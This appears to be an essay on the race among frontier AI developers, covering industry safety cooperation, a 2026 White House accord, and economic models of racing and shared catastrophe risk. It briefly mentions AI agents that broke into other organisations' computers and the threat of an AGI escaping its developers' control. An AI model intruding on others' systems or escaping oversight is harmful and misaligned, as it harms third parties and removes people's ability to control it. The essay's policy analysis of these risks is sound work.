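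OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. A year later, it gave its safety staff roughly a week for the main tests of GPT-4o, the *Washington Post* reported. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful but that it had not cut corners. The parents of a 16-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI moved GPT-4o's launch forward to beat an announcement by Google. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

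In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competition from rivals to its written safety policy. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may loosen its own requirements, provided it says so publicly and judges that the overall risk won't rise much. A developer in the dilemma zone would want such a clause. But if every developer had one, a single careless release could lead all of them to loosen their requirements.

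By December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest public models. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety, but this also added another competitor. Google started late and caught up with the help of its chips, research staff and advertising income. Meta and Musk's xAI are also competing, and Nvidia sells chips to most of the competitors. No company has taken the whole market, but each has gained customers and investment when it led.

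### Did cooperation on safety carry over?

In its 2018 roadmap, GoodAI hoped that companies would learn to trust one another while their products were still narrow. The Partnership on AI was already a suitable organisation for this. Google DeepMind (2016) announced it with Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft in September 2016, to work out good practice and explain AI to the public. According to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership*, it planned to publish research on subjects such as ethics and privacy and, at least at first, not to lobby governments. The Partnership could advise its members but not delay their products, and Google and Microsoft had belonged to it for six years when they rushed out their chatbots.

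In 2023 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded a narrower group, the Frontier Model Forum, to work on the safety of the most advanced models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that in 2026 these three companies used the forum to catch Chinese companies that were copying their models by training new ones on the models' answers. Catching them has some value for safety because copies may lack the original safeguards. It also protects the three companies' profits from common rivals, which makes it easy to agree on.

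Cooperation became more ambitious in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down, and promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination and said that each company should answer for its own products. OpenAI and Anthropic were also still negotiating a contract to test each other's commercial models, according to Rai's *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (2026).

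Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then began planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set rules for testing models before release, reporting accidents and certifying auditors. They had first wanted to build it with the government. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* relays a report in The Information that that plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House told the three companies to agree among themselves first. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments, and some people in the industry fear that the new body could become a barrier to entry. Standards that the leading companies write may favour them, as Waymo's proposals for robotaxis would favour Waymo.

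On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general.) Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord had no dates at first. The companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists as follows:

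| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

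A company could meet every deadline without learning much about its models. The accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish and has no penalties. It also leaves open who the auditors should be and how they should test, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company can therefore look for a lenient auditor. Companies don't have to publish the results, so customers and rivals may never find out which companies did badly. CASP and the NIST face tests worked partly because everyone took the same test and could see the scores.

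Even so, the accord includes Meta, which had refused broader coordination. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google or Meta, back a similar declaration launched in Paris in November. Its signatories promise to allow some independent tests and to shut systems down when things go wrong.

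Companies also cooperate with government testers. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give a federal testing centre early access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. The centre had by then completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But companies also bargained over how long the government could have a model before its release. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* reports that a draft presidential order allowed up to 90 days, technology companies asked for 14, and the June order set the limit at 30. Participation under the order was voluntary.

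Some cooperation carried over from the narrow era in that many of the same companies still meet, but there is little sign that this cooperation built enough trust for one company to wait for another. The stronger proposals of 2026 came after several of the companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and those incidents explain the timing better than the meetings that began in 2016.

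### A second prize along the way

Companies earn money from chatbots whether or not they ever build AGI. Naudé and Dimitri studied the effect of such an "intermediate prize" on a race in which every team pays its costs but only one can win. In their model, a team's chance of success rises with its own spending and falls with its rivals'. It also depends on how hard the problem is and on the highest chance the team's technology allows. Each team tries to maximise its chance of winning, as long as it expects to at least break even.

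In this model, only the team with the best combination of technology and costs enters, unless several tie exactly for best. Suppose AGI would be worth $100 billion to that team. With one set of values for the model's other parameters, it spends $20 billion for a 20% chance of success, so it breaks even on average. Now suppose the same research might produce a lesser product worth $50 billion if it doesn't lead to AGI. If the chance of getting only that product is capped at 40%, the team doubles its spending to $40 billion. Its chance of building AGI rises to about 29%, and it has a 23% chance of getting only the lesser product.

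Naudé and Dimitri conclude that an intermediate prize raises both the quality of research and the chance that someone builds a dominant AGI. They still recommend that governments offer such prizes by buying advanced AI that meets safety conditions. They also propose taxing a successful AGI more heavily the less friendly it is. But in their model, more spending raises quality, and teams do not choose between safety and speed. The result therefore helps explain why profitable products speed up a race, but it is weaker evidence that the extra money makes developers more careful.

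The prediction that few teams will compete also depends on the assumption that teams maximise their chance of winning. If the leader in the example maximised profit instead, it would spend only about $9 billion, which could leave room for a weaker rival. In 2018 Naudé and Dimitri guessed that there were about half a dozen serious contenders. That number is still roughly right, although several of the contenders are different.

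### When everyone shares the danger

In the basic race model of Han and colleagues, a careful team is safe from setbacks. But some researchers fear that an AGI could escape its developers' control and harm everybody, including companies that were careful or never joined the race.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When there are more companies, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off.

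It can be rational to run an AI company while sincerely warning that AI is dangerous. Suppose that five companies have equal chances of winning a prize worth 100, and that their race carries a 40% risk of a catastrophe in which each loses 200. Each company's expected payoff is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 200 = −68. If one company drops out and this doesn't change the risk, its expected payoff falls to −80, because the catastrophe would still hit it. So each company stays in, although all five would get zero if nobody raced.

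The same reasoning makes slowing down a collective problem. A company may support a law that binds everyone and still refuse to slow down alone. UChicago Harris (2026), summarising the study, explains that a company can sometimes do better by committing to a slower, safer course, because its rivals then slow down too. Rivals have to believe the commitment. A promise to give evaluators access is easier to check than a promise to be careful, but it doesn't limit anyone's speed.

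In this model, more money for each company always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the danger depends on the number of companies. When there are few, more money can make AGI safer because they can afford both speed and safety, but in a crowded race it makes AGI more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore see a case for mergers in some markets, or for a cautious public project, the opposite of what most competition authorities would advise.

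In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the contest for the prize from the shared danger. In the main example, three laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months if one rule set the same research effort for all three to maximise their joint payoff.

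Gan takes the 18 months, and the 75% probability of catastrophe at that speed, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories use half of their computing power to make models more capable, and sets the strength of the competition to produce that behaviour. The 69 months follow from these and other assumptions, including that safety research keeps reducing the danger over time, so neither period is a forecast. Under the common rule, the laboratories would use only 0.06% of their computing power for capability research, which is close to stopping it. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, the period would last 30 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 47%, compared with 75% at 18 months and 6% at 69 months.

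The more useful part is the comparison of motives. Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory accepts it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough to make up for getting the profits later. (The percentages refer to the danger added up over the whole period.) A racing laboratory requires about 8.3%:

- 0.25% is for the delay in its profits, as under the common rule.
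- 0.5% is there because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates.
- 7.5% is there because delay lowers its chance of winning the prize.

The contest looks like a much larger force than the laboratories' failure to count all the danger they create, but the two reinforce each other, so the contest's share depends on which is removed first. If Gan removes the contest first, 91% of the difference in catastrophe risk between the race and the common rule disappears. If he first makes each laboratory count all the danger it creates, the contest accounts for 39%. The average is 65%, but it drops to 44% when the assumed risk at full speed is 25%, so someone who thinks the danger is smaller has reason to blame the contest less.

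Gan is less hopeful about commitments than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If one of the three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for everyone would achieve. If the slowdown is small, the others might even speed up. In a race of three, they slow down in response only if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory would have without it. In a race of four, the prize must be worth more than eight times that amount, so commitments work best when there are few rivals and a large prize.

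The White House accord does not slow the race in this model, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed. If audits led all three companies to raise the share of computing power they use for safety from 5% to 25%, they would also race harder, and the risk would fall only to 54%. A real audit could reduce the risk further if it found a fault serious enough to stop a launch, a possibility the model doesn't include.

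Gan also finds that ideal open publication would slow the laboratories to the common pace, because no laboratory can get ahead when all of them have every discovery at once. In practice, companies publish late and keep some results private. Open publication would also help foreign rivals, and Stable Diffusion showed how quickly users can put an open model to harmful use.

### Competing on tools and leaving AGI unbuilt

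If the AGI prize is the main problem, governments could ban anyone from building AGI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, argues for this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would stop companies from building systems that match or exceed the best humans in autonomy, breadth and intelligence all at once. They could still compete to build "Tool AI", which has only one or two of these. A superhuman protein program would be allowed, and so would a broad assistant that leaves the important decisions to people.

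Aguirre proposes four measures to enforce the limit. Governments would track the computing power used for AI and cap how much anyone may use to train or run a model. Developers of the most dangerous combinations would have to pay for any harm even if they had not been negligent, while makers of limited tools would get some protection from lawsuits. Finally, safety rules would be stricter for riskier systems. He thinks this is practical because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

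The main attraction of delaying AGI is that much of what people want from AI doesn't require it. Biologists already use AlphaFold, and radiologists in Sweden found more cancers with a program that only reads mammograms. Aguirre concedes in "Engineering the future", a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, that cures for some diseases would take longer, and he calls this a real drawback. He answers that humanity can build AGI later, once it knows how to do so safely, but may not be able to undo a mistake. That argument is strong if the danger is as large as he believes, but the deaths of people waiting for a cure count for more if the danger is small.

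The border would be hard to police because inspectors can count chips but can't easily measure how independent or broad a system is. A cap on computing power would also have to keep falling as researchers learned to train equally capable models with less. Aguirre would allow companies to combine many limited components into a broad and highly capable system, as long as people can monitor and control it. This resembles the "Swiss Army knife" path from the 2017 Tokyo workshop. A company could legally build such a system and then remove the human approvals one by one to keep up with rivals' faster products.

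General models also outperform many specialised ones, so a company limited to narrow products might struggle to keep its customers. In 2024 Google DeepMind needed two specialised programs to reach silver-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and they took up to three days on some of them. A year later a version of its general model, Gemini, reached gold-medal standard within the contest's four and a half hours. General models have also begun to beat some specialised programs at protein design, though not at predicting a protein's structure. If this continues, keeping the ban would mean giving up more every year, and companies would have more to gain by breaking it.

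Aguirre can reply that his plan allows a broad model if it isn't independent or isn't smarter than the best humans. That would allow many of today's uses. But companies are now competing to sell agents that work for hours without supervision, so the plan would restrict products that customers are starting to pay for.

Competition on tools would not be harmless either. Aguirre lists addictive feeds, fake sexual pictures and lost jobs among the problems that would remain, and he admits that society has so far failed to control the contest for people's attention. He considers these problems manageable, unlike an uncontrollable AGI.

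The plan would eventually need an agreement between countries, above all the United States and China, because any company or country that stopped alone would leave the prize to others. Aguirre thinks governments could agree out of self-interest, since even the country that won a race to build an uncontrollable system would lose control of it.
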